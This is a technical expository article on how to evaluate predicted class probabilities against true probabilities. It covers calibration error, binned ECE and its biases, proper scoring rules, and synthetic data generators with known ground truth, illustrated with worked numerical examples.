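# Evaluating predicted class probabilities against known true probabilities

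## What are predicted class probabilities normally checked against?

A probabilistic classifier is a model that reports how likely an input is to belong to a class, instead of only naming the class. A spam filter may give an e-mail a 70 per cent chance of being spam. A medical model may estimate the probability that a tissue sample contains cancer, and a financial model may estimate the probability that a company will default. People use these probabilities to decide what to do. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give a standard example in which a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed case. The least harmful rule is then to act only when the probability exceeds 0.8. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If half of the cases that a model rates at 0.85 turn out negative, acting on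 them does more harm than leaving them alone.

### One label per input

Suppose that there are two classes. Write X for the input and Y for its label, with Y = 1 if the input belongs to the class of interest (a "positive") and Y = 0 if it does not. Ideally one would compare predictions with the true class probability,

Q = P(Y = 1 | X),

which is the probability of the class given all the information available to the predictor, as fixed by the process that generates the data. If Q is 0.9 for some description of a borrower, then in the long run nine in ten borrowers who fit exactly that description default. The predicted probability, S, is the number that a model reports for the same input. Q belongs to the task and is the same for every model, whereas S differs from one model to the next.

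A test set contains inputs X and labels Y but not the true probabilities Q. Each input has a single label, which is either 0 or 1, so it can never equal a prediction of 0.7. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) illustrates this with two inputs that both receive a prediction of 0.7. The prediction is off by 0.3 for the input labeled 1 and by 0.7 for the input labeled 0. Neither error is evidence that the prediction is wrong, because a true probability of 0.7 would produce both labels.

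The average of many labels for the same input would approach Q, but real data rarely include more than one. For example, a borrower either defaults next year or does not, and no other borrower matches the first in every detail. Kull and Flach (2015) use Q and S in this sense in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, and remark that turning a model's scores into the true probabilities is "clearly impossible to do in practice".

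### Grouping inputs by their predictions

Weather forecasters faced this difficulty long before machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK Met Office, which used to tell the public that an 80 per cent chance of rain means it should rain on about 80 per cent of the days that get such a forecast. One dry day does not refute the forecast, but a long run of days with the same forecast would if half of them were dry.

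The same idea carries over to any classifier. Take all the inputs that receive one particular prediction, and ask how many of them are positive. That frequency is the calibrated value,

C = P(Y = 1 | S).

C has a simple relation to Q. Among the inputs that share a prediction, each contributes positives at its own rate Q, so the overall rate of positives is the average of those rates, weighted by how often each input occurs. In symbols,

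C = E(Q | S),

where E stands for the average over the population. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, state this identity for two classes. It rests on the fact that the model computes S from X alone: for anyone who already has the input, the prediction adds no information about the label. Unlike Q, C depends on the model, because the model decides which inputs end up sharing a prediction.

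A model is calibrated if S = C for every prediction it makes. Lane's example is ten cases with a prediction of 0.7, of which seven turn out positive. On those ten cases the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it misses every single label by 0.3 or 0.7. When S and C differ, the calibration error gives the size of the discrepancy as an average over the population:

calibration error = E|S − C|.

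Most authors use "calibrated" to mean S = C, and the word has that meaning below. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, instead reserve "perfectly calibrated" for a model whose prediction equals the long-run frequency for each separate input (S = Q). They add that nobody can verify this property empirically, and that the calibration literature therefore compares predictions with the frequencies in a test set.

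C is not in the test set either. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that it "is never observed and has to be estimated from data". Estimating it is possible because this requires many inputs with the same prediction, rather than many copies of the same input. But most models output continuous values, so hardly any two test inputs receive exactly the same prediction. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat all predictions in a bin as equal.

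A reliability diagram plots the average prediction in each bin on the horizontal axis against the share of positives on the vertical axis. A calibrated model gives points near the diagonal. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues reproduces a table from 1920 that makes the same comparison for 123 rain forecasts in ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent (53 per cent), so those forecasts were somewhat too low. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 per cent (23 per cent), so those were about right.

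To turn the diagram into one number, take the gap between the average prediction and the share of positives in each bin, and average the gaps with weights according to how many inputs the bins hold. With n test inputs, of which n_m fall into bin m, the formula is

binned ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |ȳ_m − s̄_m|,

where s̄_m is the average prediction in bin m and ȳ_m is the share of positives. ECE stands for expected calibration error, although Silva Filho and colleagues prefer "estimated calibration error", since the number comes from a sample. They also work through a small case with 30 inputs and five bins:

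| Predictions | Inputs | Average prediction | Share of positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average of the gaps is about 0.19. More than half of it comes from the seven inputs with predictions of 0.7 or 0.8, only two of which are positive. The top bin has just two inputs, so its share of positives could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, however good the model is, which suggests how binning can introduce errors.

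The formula in this form dates from 2015, when *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht) used it with ten bins to compare ways of correcting a classifier's output. It became widely known through *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a small, old image classifier with a much deeper, newer one. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the new network was more accurate but considerably more confident than its accuracy justified. The 2017 version of the measure uses only the class with the highest predicted probability, and compares that probability with how often the model is right. If a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. The 2015 and 2017 versions can give different results for the same model,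 even with only two classes.

Interest in calibration grew quickly after that paper. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, with roughly ten new ones a year recently, but binned ECE remains a routine choice in applied work. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, computes the ECE by sorting held-out images into 15 bins with equal numbers of images. It also reports several other measures, partly because the ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, a study of language models that assign codes to clinical documents, uses the version from Guo and colleagues, which it describes as common in practice.

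### Scoring each prediction against its label

There is an older approach that needs no groups. It gives each prediction a penalty that depends on the label, and then averages the penalties over the test set. Two penalties are in general use. The Brier score is the squared difference between prediction and label,

(S − Y)²,

and the log loss is −log S if the label is 1 and −log(1 − S) if the label is 0. A prediction of 0.7 thus costs 0.09 in Brier score if the label is 1, and 0.49 if it is 0. With natural logarithms the corresponding log losses are about 0.36 and 1.20. Log loss is much harsher on confident mistakes: a model that gives probability zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite loss.

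The Brier score takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed in order to look good. His example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts score 0.19, while a forecaster with no skill who says 0.3 every time scores 0.42. (Brier added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his numbers are twice those of the formula above.)

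Honest forecasts pay off under this score because of what happens on average. For an input with true probability Q, the label is 1 with probability Q and 0 with probability 1 − Q, so the expected Brier score of a prediction S is

Q(1 − S)² + (1 − Q)S² = (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q).

Only the term (S − Q)² depends on the prediction, and it is zero exactly when S = Q. If Q is 0.9, the expected score is 0.09 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.13 for a prediction of 0.7. A loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. This score and log loss are both examples.

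A proper scoring rule does, in a sense, check S against Q, although Q appears nowhere in the data. But the score also includes the other term, which depends on how predictable the inputs are. An average Brier score of 0.13 could come from a model that is wrong about fairly predictable inputs, or from a perfect model on inputs that are harder to predict. Kull and Flach give an example with eight inputs on which two models have log losses of 0.717 and 0.684. Because they specified Q for every input, they could also calculate the log loss of the true probabilities, 0.520, which is the minimum against which both models can be judged. With labels alone, we could rank the two models but not tell how far either was from that minimum.

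### An example with four kinds of input

A small invented task illustrates all of these quantities. Its inputs come in four equally common kinds, a, b, c and d, with true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Model A and Model B each give one prediction for a and b and another for c and d.

| Kind of input | True probability Q | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Calibrated value C (both models) |
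|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

C, in the last column, is the average of Q over the inputs with the same prediction. It is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 for a and b, and (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 for c and d. C is the same for both models because they group the inputs in the same way, and the probabilities they predict for each group don't affect it.

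Model A's predictions of 0.7 and 0.2 match C, so it is calibrated and its calibration error is zero, even though neither a nor b has a true probability of 0.7. Model B predicts 0.8 for a and b, which is 0.1 above C, and its prediction for c and d matches C. Each pair makes up half of all inputs, so Model B's calibration error is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

A tester could see something close to this in a test set without knowing Q. Suppose the test set has 4,000 inputs, 1,000 of each kind, and the labels come out exactly in proportion. Then 900 of the a's and 500 of the b's are positive, so 1,400 of the 2,000 inputs that Model B rates at 0.8 are positive. That is a share of 0.7 and a gap of 0.1. For c and d, 400 of 2,000 are positive, and there is no gap. The binned ECE is 0.05, as expected. An actual sample would deviate from these proportions by chance, and the two shares would not show that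 each group mixes two kinds of input.

Q is known in the invented task because the task starts with it, and the same is possible on a larger scale. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates cases such as a company seeking credit, describes each one in a short text, and calculates the exact probability of the outcome given that text. For one company, the probability of default is 0.123. A model's answer can be compared directly with that figure, without bins or labels. This compares S with Q, whereas calibration compares S with C, and Model A shows that the two comparisons can give different results.

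## How can the true probability of a class be known?

Researchers can know the true class probability when they make the data themselves. They specify a generator, a complete description of the random process that produces inputs and labels, and a computer draws as many examples from it as they need. The most direct method is to choose the true probabilities first. In the synthetic data of *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), every input is a number x drawn from a normal distribution, and a function chosen in advance gives the probability of a positive label at each x. The computer then labels the input positive with that probability. It can draw any number of labels for the same input, and one part of the data has 100 independent labels for each of 5,000 inputs.

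*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a generator that comes with its own model. The input U is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The true and predicted probabilities are

Q = σ(2U) and S = σ(AU),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and A controls how extreme the predictions are. With A = 2 every prediction is exactly right. With A = 4 the model is overconfident: at U = 0.5 it predicts 0.88, while the true probability is 0.73. No two inputs share a prediction, so grouping by prediction never mixes inputs with different true probabilities, and C equals Q. The calibration error is then an integral with an exact solution, which is about 0.114 for A = 4.

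For more complicated inputs, a sensible Q is hard to write down directly. It is often easier to describe what the members of each class look like and calculate Q from that description.

### From class densities to Q

Suppose that the generator draws the label first, and then draws an input that is typical of that class. Write w₁ and w₂ for the shares of the two classes. Write f₁(x) and f₂(x) for their densities, which measure how common inputs near x are within each class. Among all the inputs near x, class 1 contributes an amount proportional to w₁f₁(x) and class 2 an amount proportional to w₂f₂(x). If class 1 is the positive class, its share is

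Q(x) = w₁f₁(x) / (w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)).

The generator produces an input from a label, so we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the label given only the input.

Grefsrud and colleagues built two data sets in this way. An input is a point in the plane, at a distance r from the origin. The computer picks one of the two classes with equal probability, then a direction at random, and then the distance. In their dataset A, the distance follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers that has a shape and a scale parameter. Class 1 has shape 5 and scale 2, which gives an average distance of 10. Class 2 has shape 3 and scale 6, with an average of 18. The densities are

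f₁(r) = r⁴ e^(−r/2) / 768 and f₂(r) = r² e^(−r/6) / 432.

The two classes are equally common, so w₁ and w₂ cancel. The direction has the same distribution in both classes and cancels too. What remains is the ratio of the densities, which gives the odds of class 1:

Q / (1 − Q) = f₁(r) / f₂(r) = 0.5625 r² e^(−r/3).

To get Q, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

| Distance r | Density in class 1 | Density in class 2 | Odds of class 1 | Q |
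|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0077 | 0.0066 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.0840 | 0.0307 | 2.74 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.0877 | 0.0437 | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.0095 | 0.0330 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.0003 | 0.0140 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Q reaches its maximum at r = 6, so a model that gives class 1 a probability of 90 per cent is overconfident wherever the point lies. The most accurate rule is to choose class 1 when r is between about 1.8 and 14.2, and class 2 otherwise. This rule is wrong about 29 per cent of the time, which is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the information it gets. An accuracy of about 71 per cent is therefore the best possible here, though it might look mediocre on a real data set.

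The formula also gives Q where data are scarce. A test set of 10,000 points contains only about four points of class 1 beyond r = 30, far too few to show how Q changes there by counting. Grefsrud and colleagues could therefore compare the predictions of six learning methods with the exact curve even at distances that rarely occur in the data.

The same calculation works for pictures if we can compute the density of any picture within its class. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses normalizing flows to compute it. A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers by reversible steps, and training makes those numbers look like draws from a normal distribution. The density of the picture is the normal density of its numbers, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that picture. Running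 the network backwards turns random numbers into new pictures. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already used such networks to construct tasks with a known Bayes error.

Khorasani and colleagues trained one flow on photographs of cats, one on dogs and one on wild animals, then kept the flows fixed. They used the flows to generate 50,000 labeled pictures and calculated Q for each with Bayes' rule. These probabilities are exact for pictures from the flows but may be wrong for photographs, which the flows did not generate. Khorasani and colleagues therefore describe the flows as a synthetic world, not an approximation to nature.

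The animal pictures are also very easy to classify, with a Bayes error of 0.23 per cent. At most 2.3 per cent of them can therefore have a probability below 0.9 for their most likely class, so a model should make uncertain predictions for few of them. A harder set, based on small pictures from the ImageNet collection, has a Bayes error of about 4 per cent.

### Adding up hidden states

A generator can also calculate the label from causes that the predictor sees only in part. Consider an invented world in which a committee accepts or rejects papers. Each paper has two qualities, A and B, which are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A third factor, R, represents luck. It is −1 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.1. The three factors are independent, and the committee accepts a paper if

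A + B + R ≥ 2.

The three factors together determine the committee's decision, but the predictor never has access to R, so the outcome remains uncertain.

To find Q for a given description, list every combination of factors that fits it and add up the probabilities. Then work out what share of the total belongs to combinations that lead to acceptance. For a paper with A = B = 1, there are three combinations. R = −1 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 and leads to rejection, while R = 0 (0.2) and R = 1 (0.025) lead to acceptance. Q is therefore 0.225/0.25 = 0.9. A paper with only one of the two qualities needs R = 1 and has Q = 0.1. A paper with neither has no chance. In general, with z for a complete combination of factors,

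Q(x) = (total probability of all z that give description x and a positive label) / (total probability of all z that give description x).

Dai and colleagues use this formula for two of the three tasks in ProbabilityBench. Eight factors with three levels each give 6,561 combinations, and luck and context add more, but a computer can still go through all of them.

Their remaining task has too many possible inputs for that. The predictor sees a code of 16 letters and must say whether the sender has planted a secret letter at a particular position. There are about 4 × 10²² such codes, but the other 15 letters are equally likely either way and cancel. Suppose the predictor knows that the secret is one of m letters, and one of those m letters does appear at the position in question. If the sender planted the secret, the chance of seeing that particular letter was 1/m. If not, it was 1/26. The sender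 plants the secret half of the time, so by Bayes' rule

Q = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m).

For m = 8 this is 0.76. If the letter at the position is not one of the m candidates, Q is zero.

### The true probability depends on what the predictor sees

Now hide B from the predictor in the world of the committee. Six combinations fit the description A = 1:

| B | R | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
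| 0 | −1 | 0.025 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0.025 | accept |
| 1 | −1 | 0.025 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 | accept |

The accepted combinations add up to 0.25 out of 0.5, so Q is 0.5. A paper with A = B = 1 therefore has a true class probability of 0.9 for a predictor that sees both qualities and 0.5 for one that sees only A. The two numbers are equally correct. A predictor that sees only A and answers 0.9 for every paper with A = 1 will be far too optimistic, since only half of those papers are accepted.

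Hiding B also raises the Bayes error. With both qualities visible, the best guess is wrong in 10 per cent of cases when at least one quality is present and never when both are absent, so the error is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. With B hidden, the best guess is wrong half of the time when A = 1 and 5 per cent of the time when A = 0, so the error is 0.275. The last column below gives the average of Q(1 − Q), which is the expected Brier score when every prediction equals Q.

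| What the predictor sees | Values of Q | Bayes error | Average of Q(1 − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and R | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0, 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| A only | 0.05 or 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.149 |
| nothing | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.199 |

Hiding A as well does not increase the Bayes error further. A predictor that sees only A can do no better than always guessing "reject", which it could also do without A. The predicted probabilities do get worse, as the last column shows. The Bayes error measures only how often the best guess is wrong, so it may not reflect a loss of information that matters to anyone who uses the probabilities.

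The last column, which researchers often call irreducible because more training data will not lower it, is irreducible only for a given set of features. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a hidden state of the world to their analysis and split what is irreducible for one set of features into a part that would disappear if the predictor saw the hidden state and a part that would remain. In the committee's world, the 0.149 for a predictor that sees only A consists of 0.081 from not seeing B and 0.068 from luck. If the predictor saw R as well as B, the 0.068 would also vanish. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a geometric example in which two classes overlap along one axis but separate completely once a second measurement is available. They conclude that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not absolute.

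Additional features reduce the uncertainty on average, but they can increase it for a particular input by moving Q away from 0 or 1. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that looks almost impossible to sell until one learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which brings the probability of a sale closer to one half. Similarly, papers with A = 0 have a 0.05 probability of acceptance, which rises to 0.1 if B is 1.

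Anyone who builds such a test must therefore calculate Q from exactly what the model receives, which is easy to get wrong. Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020), in *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, drew 100 points per class from normal distributions and calculated the true probabilities from the densities at each point. To make the task harder, they gave the classifiers only features derived from the coordinates. The calculated probabilities are the right target only if those features preserve everything that the coordinates reveal about the class. Otherwise even a perfect classifier could not reproduce them. Dai and colleagues had to rule out a similar problem when they turned lists of factors into short texts. They gave each visible value its own fixed phrase, so that a reader can recover the list from the text, and the wording depends only on what is in the list.

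### Drawing the predictions first

Many tests of calibration measures use a generator that has no inputs. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, wanted data for which they knew the model's calibration error, so that they could check different ways of estimating it. They drew predictions at random and then drew a label for each one. Each prediction is a list of ten probabilities, one per class, and most of the lists strongly favor one or a few classes, much like a trained network's predictions.

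Widmann and colleagues used three rules to assign labels. The first draws each label from the predicted probabilities, which makes the model perfectly calibrated. The second does this half of the time and otherwise assigns class 1. The third ignores the prediction and picks one of the ten classes at random. They derive a formula for the calibration error under such rules, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the ten classes. The errors for the three rules are 0, 0.45 and about 0.71, respectively.

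A case with two classes shows why C is known here. Suppose that half of the labels follow the prediction and the other half are always positive. Then

C = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × 1,

so a prediction of 0.4 has a calibrated value of 0.7 and is 0.3 too low. No binning is necessary, because the rule that generates the labels is itself the relation between S and C.

But this kind of generator does not determine Q. Widmann and colleagues specify the predictions and labels "without considering X", and without an input there is no probability of the class given the input. Suppose a generator produces the prediction 0.7 and makes 70 per cent of the labels positive. Every input with that prediction could have Q = 0.7, or the inputs could have different values of Q, as they do for Model A's prediction of 0.7. The predictions and labels have the same distribution in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell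 the cases apart.

Researchers can therefore use such data to check whether an estimate of the calibration error, which depends only on S and C, is close to the correct value. They can't use it to measure how far predictions are from the true probabilities of individual inputs, or how much a model loses by giving the same prediction to inputs that differ. The same limit applies when researchers keep a real model's predictions and replace only the labels, as Berta and colleagues do. The new labels depend on the input only through the prediction, so Q equals C for every input, even if the two differed in the original data.

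A generator that fixes Q is more informative, because C is the average of Q over the inputs that share a prediction. With four kinds of input, one can calculate that average by hand. When a neural network gives almost every input a slightly different prediction, there is usually no formula for the average, so researchers have to approximate C even though they know every Q exactly.

### A second target for a learner with limited data

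A model that has seen only a few examples cannot be expected to find the true class probability Q, however well it learns. For example, in a task without features, all labels might come from tosses of the same biased coin. An experimenter picks Q, the coin's probability of a positive label, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The model doesn't know Q and sees a single toss, which is positive. What probability of a positive label should it predict for the next toss?

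Before the toss, every bias was equally plausible. A bias of q produces a positive with probability q, so after one positive the plausibility of each bias is proportional to q. Scaled so that the total is one, the density is 2q, and its average is

∫₀¹ q · 2q dq = 2/3.

This is the posterior predictive, the probability that an ideal learner gives to the class after seeing the training data (and the input, if there is one). The raw frequency of positives is 1 out of 1, which would make the next toss a certainty. Grefsrud and colleagues obtain both answers from one formula. After s positives in N tosses, the prediction is

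(s + α) / (N + 2α),

where α describes the prior, meaning what the learner assumes before seeing any data. With α = 1 all biases are equally plausible and the result is 2/3. As α approaches 0 the formula approaches the raw frequency. That limit corresponds to assuming that the coin always lands on the same side, in which case a single toss does settle the matter. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) uses the same family of priors as a reference for the coin predictions of language models.

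The true probability of a class given only the training data depends on the prior. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which compares small language-model-like networks with ideal learners, includes coins whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. After one positive toss, 0.8 is four times as plausible as 0.2, so the posterior predictive is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Although no coin has a bias of 0.68, if the experimenter repeats the game many times, the next toss will be positive in about 68 per cent of the games that started with a positive. The posterior predictive is therefore a true class probability for someone who sees the training data but not the coin's bias. The bias plays the same role here as the hidden quality B did for the committee.

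The choice of target affects which model looks better. Suppose a rival model predicts 0.8 after one positive toss. In 80 per cent of such games, the coin's bias is 0.8, so the rival is exactly right and the ideal learner is off by 0.12. In the remaining 20 per cent, the rival is off by 0.6 and the ideal learner by 0.48. The average squared error is 0.072 for the rival and 0.058 for the ideal learner. An experimenter who used a single coin with a bias of 0.8 would prefer the rival, even though one positive toss does not justify its prediction.

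Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to tests that fix one true function because a model can match that function by luck where the training data are too sparse to identify it. They propose averaging a model's error over all the functions that remain plausible given the training data. With squared error, this average is the spread of the plausible functions, which no learner can avoid, plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the posterior predictive. For the rival above, these two terms are 0.058 and 0.014.

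Such an average requires that the experimenter actually drew the truth from the prior. Wizgall and colleagues do this by using random functions of a known type to generate new outcomes for the inputs of 13 real data sets. Their outcomes are numbers rather than classes, but the same argument applies. With real outcomes, nobody knows the right prior, so two careful statisticians could calculate different posterior predictives from the same data. The disagreement matters less as the data grow. After 700 positives in 1,000 tosses, for example, the flat prior gives 0.6996, close to the raw frequency of 0.7.

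This target suits networks that learn from examples in their input, because each input can contain a new task. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) calls such tests "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, the generator creates a random one-to-one pairing of V symbols and reveals it one pair at a time. After k pairs, the partner of a new symbol is equally likely to be any of the V − k symbols not yet used as partners. Memorizing old pairings does not help, because each input has a new one. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) adds uncertainty about the type of rule, so the ideal prediction averages over both the types of rule and the rules within each type.

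The 2025 experiments compare the entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, with the entropy of the ideal prediction. Agreement on entropy is weaker evidence than agreement on the probabilities themselves, because with two classes, predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 for the same class have equal entropy, but if one is right, the other is wrong by 0.4.

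## What goes wrong when calibration is estimated with bins?

Binned ECE can underestimate or overestimate the calibration error. Errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin, which makes the estimate too low. The share of positives in a bin also varies by chance, which tends to make the estimate too high. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions both problems for two classes, and both follow from short calculations.

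### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for half of its inputs and 0.8 for the other half, but 80 per cent of the inputs with a prediction of 0.6 are positive and only 60 per cent of those with a prediction of 0.8 are. Every prediction is off by 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.2. If all the inputs go into one bin from 0.5 to 1, the average prediction is 0.7 and, with unlimited data, so is the share of positives. The binned calibration error is therefore zero.

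Few real models would get the order wrong like this, but an overconfident model also has errors of both signs. In the generator described earlier, with Q = σ(2U) and overconfident predictions S = σ(4U), the predictions are too low below 0.5 and too high above it, and the calibration error is 0.114. A single bin gives zero. Two bins that meet at 0.5 give the full 0.114, because neither contains errors of both signs. Three equal-width bins give 0.107, because errors cancel in the middle one.

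In none of these cases does the binned value exceed the calibration error, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data it never can. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute value is convex. With unlimited data, the share of positives in a bin is the average of C over that bin, so the gap is the absolute value of the average of C − S. Therefore

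|E(C − S | bin)| ≤ E(|C − S| | bin).

Multiplying both sides by the share of inputs in the bin and summing over all bins gives the binned value on the left and the calibration error, E|S − C|, on the right. The two are equal only if C − S never changes sign within a bin.

By the same argument, splitting existing bins can raise the binned value but cannot lower it. The value in the example could fall because going from two equal bins to three removes the boundary at 0.5, so it is not a split.

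A bin can hide a large calibration error. Suppose predictions are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and every input with a prediction below 0.5 is positive while every input with a prediction above 0.5 is negative. In a bin from 0.4 to 0.6, the average prediction and the share of positives are both 0.5, yet every prediction is wrong by at least 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show that, for any bins fixed in advance, it is possible to construct data like this with a binned estimate of zero and a true calibration error of at least 0.49.

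Other estimation methods face the same difficulty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) quantifies it for the average squared calibration error. If a model's predictions can take any value in some interval around c, then for every method there are data on which its average result is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. This bound is 0.125 for c = 0.5, and a larger test set does not reduce it.

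These results rely on data in which the frequency of positives jumps between almost identical predictions. Chatterjee and Barber expect the relation between S and C to be smooth or steadily increasing for standard classifiers. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, also argue that C should not fall as S rises if a model was trained by minimizing log loss. This assumption about the model seems reasonable, but Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify smoothness in practice. Cancellation can also occur when the relation is increasing, as the overconfident model shows.

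### Gaps that arise by chance

With a limited test set, even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive binned ECE. Suppose such a model predicts p for all m inputs in a bin. Each label is positive with probability p, so the share of positives has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m).

The gap is the absolute difference between this share and p. If m is fairly large, the difference is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is

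2 ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = √(2/π) ≈ 0.8.

So the expected gap of a perfect predictor is

expected gap ≈ 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/m).

Chance makes the share too high in some bins and too low in others. Binned ECE averages the absolute values of these deviations, so they add up instead of cancelling.

A test set of 1,000 cases split into 15 bins of equal size has about 67 cases per bin. If all predictions are near 0.5, the expected binned ECE of a perfect predictor is 0.8 × √(0.25/67), or about 0.05. It is about 0.03 if they are near 0.9, and about 0.04 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model with a binned ECE of 0.04 on 1,000 cases may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

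The effect occurs even with few bins. Model A, from the example with four kinds of input, makes only two predictions, and both match C. If we test it on 200 cases, 100 for each prediction, the expected gap is 0.037 for the prediction of 0.7 and 0.032 for the prediction of 0.2. The expected binned ECE is therefore about 0.034, although the calibration error is zero. Model B, which predicts 0.8 where Model A predicts 0.7, has a calibration error of 0.05 and an expected binned ECE of about 0.066 on the same cases. Chance adds 0.034 to Model A's result but only 0.016 to Model B's, because a chance deviation is almost as likely to shrink the real gap of 0.1 at Model B's prediction of 0.8 as to widen it, while any deviation widens a gap of zero.

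Chance can also reverse the ranking. If more than 75 of the 100 inputs in the first group are positive, the fraction of positives is closer to 0.8 than to 0.7, and Model B gets the lower binned ECE. This happens in about 11 per cent of such test sets.

Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern with more realistic predictions. They simulated models whose predictions had the same distribution as those of trained image classifiers, and chose the relation between S and C themselves, so that they knew the calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 200 cases, a binned estimate of 12 per cent could correspond to a calibration error of 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the predictions were distributed. With 5,000 cases the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points. (They used the square root of the average squared gap,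 which is usually somewhat larger than the average gap.)

More data will not help if the number of bins grows in proportion to it. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that binned measures then reach a "noise floor". As long as the number of labels per bin stays bounded, the expected value for a calibrated model stays above some positive number, however large the test set. With 16 observations per bin, as in their example, and evenly spread predictions, the formula above gives a floor of about 0.08. In their simulations, a calibrated and a miscalibrated dataset had nearly the same binned values at every sample size.

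### How many bins?

Fewer bins hide more error, and more bins add more noise. If n test cases are divided equally among B bins, each bin has n/B of them, and the expected binned ECE of a perfect predictor becomes

0.8 · √(p(1 − p) · B/n).

Doubling the number of bins thus raises the noise by about 40 per cent, and halving the noise takes four times as many cases.

An invented model illustrates the conflict. Its predictions S are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the calibrated value C = S + 0.05 sin(20πS) oscillates around S in ten waves. The model's calibration error is 0.03. The table compares its binned ECE on unlimited data with the binned ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have by chance alone.

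| Equal bins | Wavy model, unlimited data | Calibrated model, 1,000 cases | Calibrated model, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

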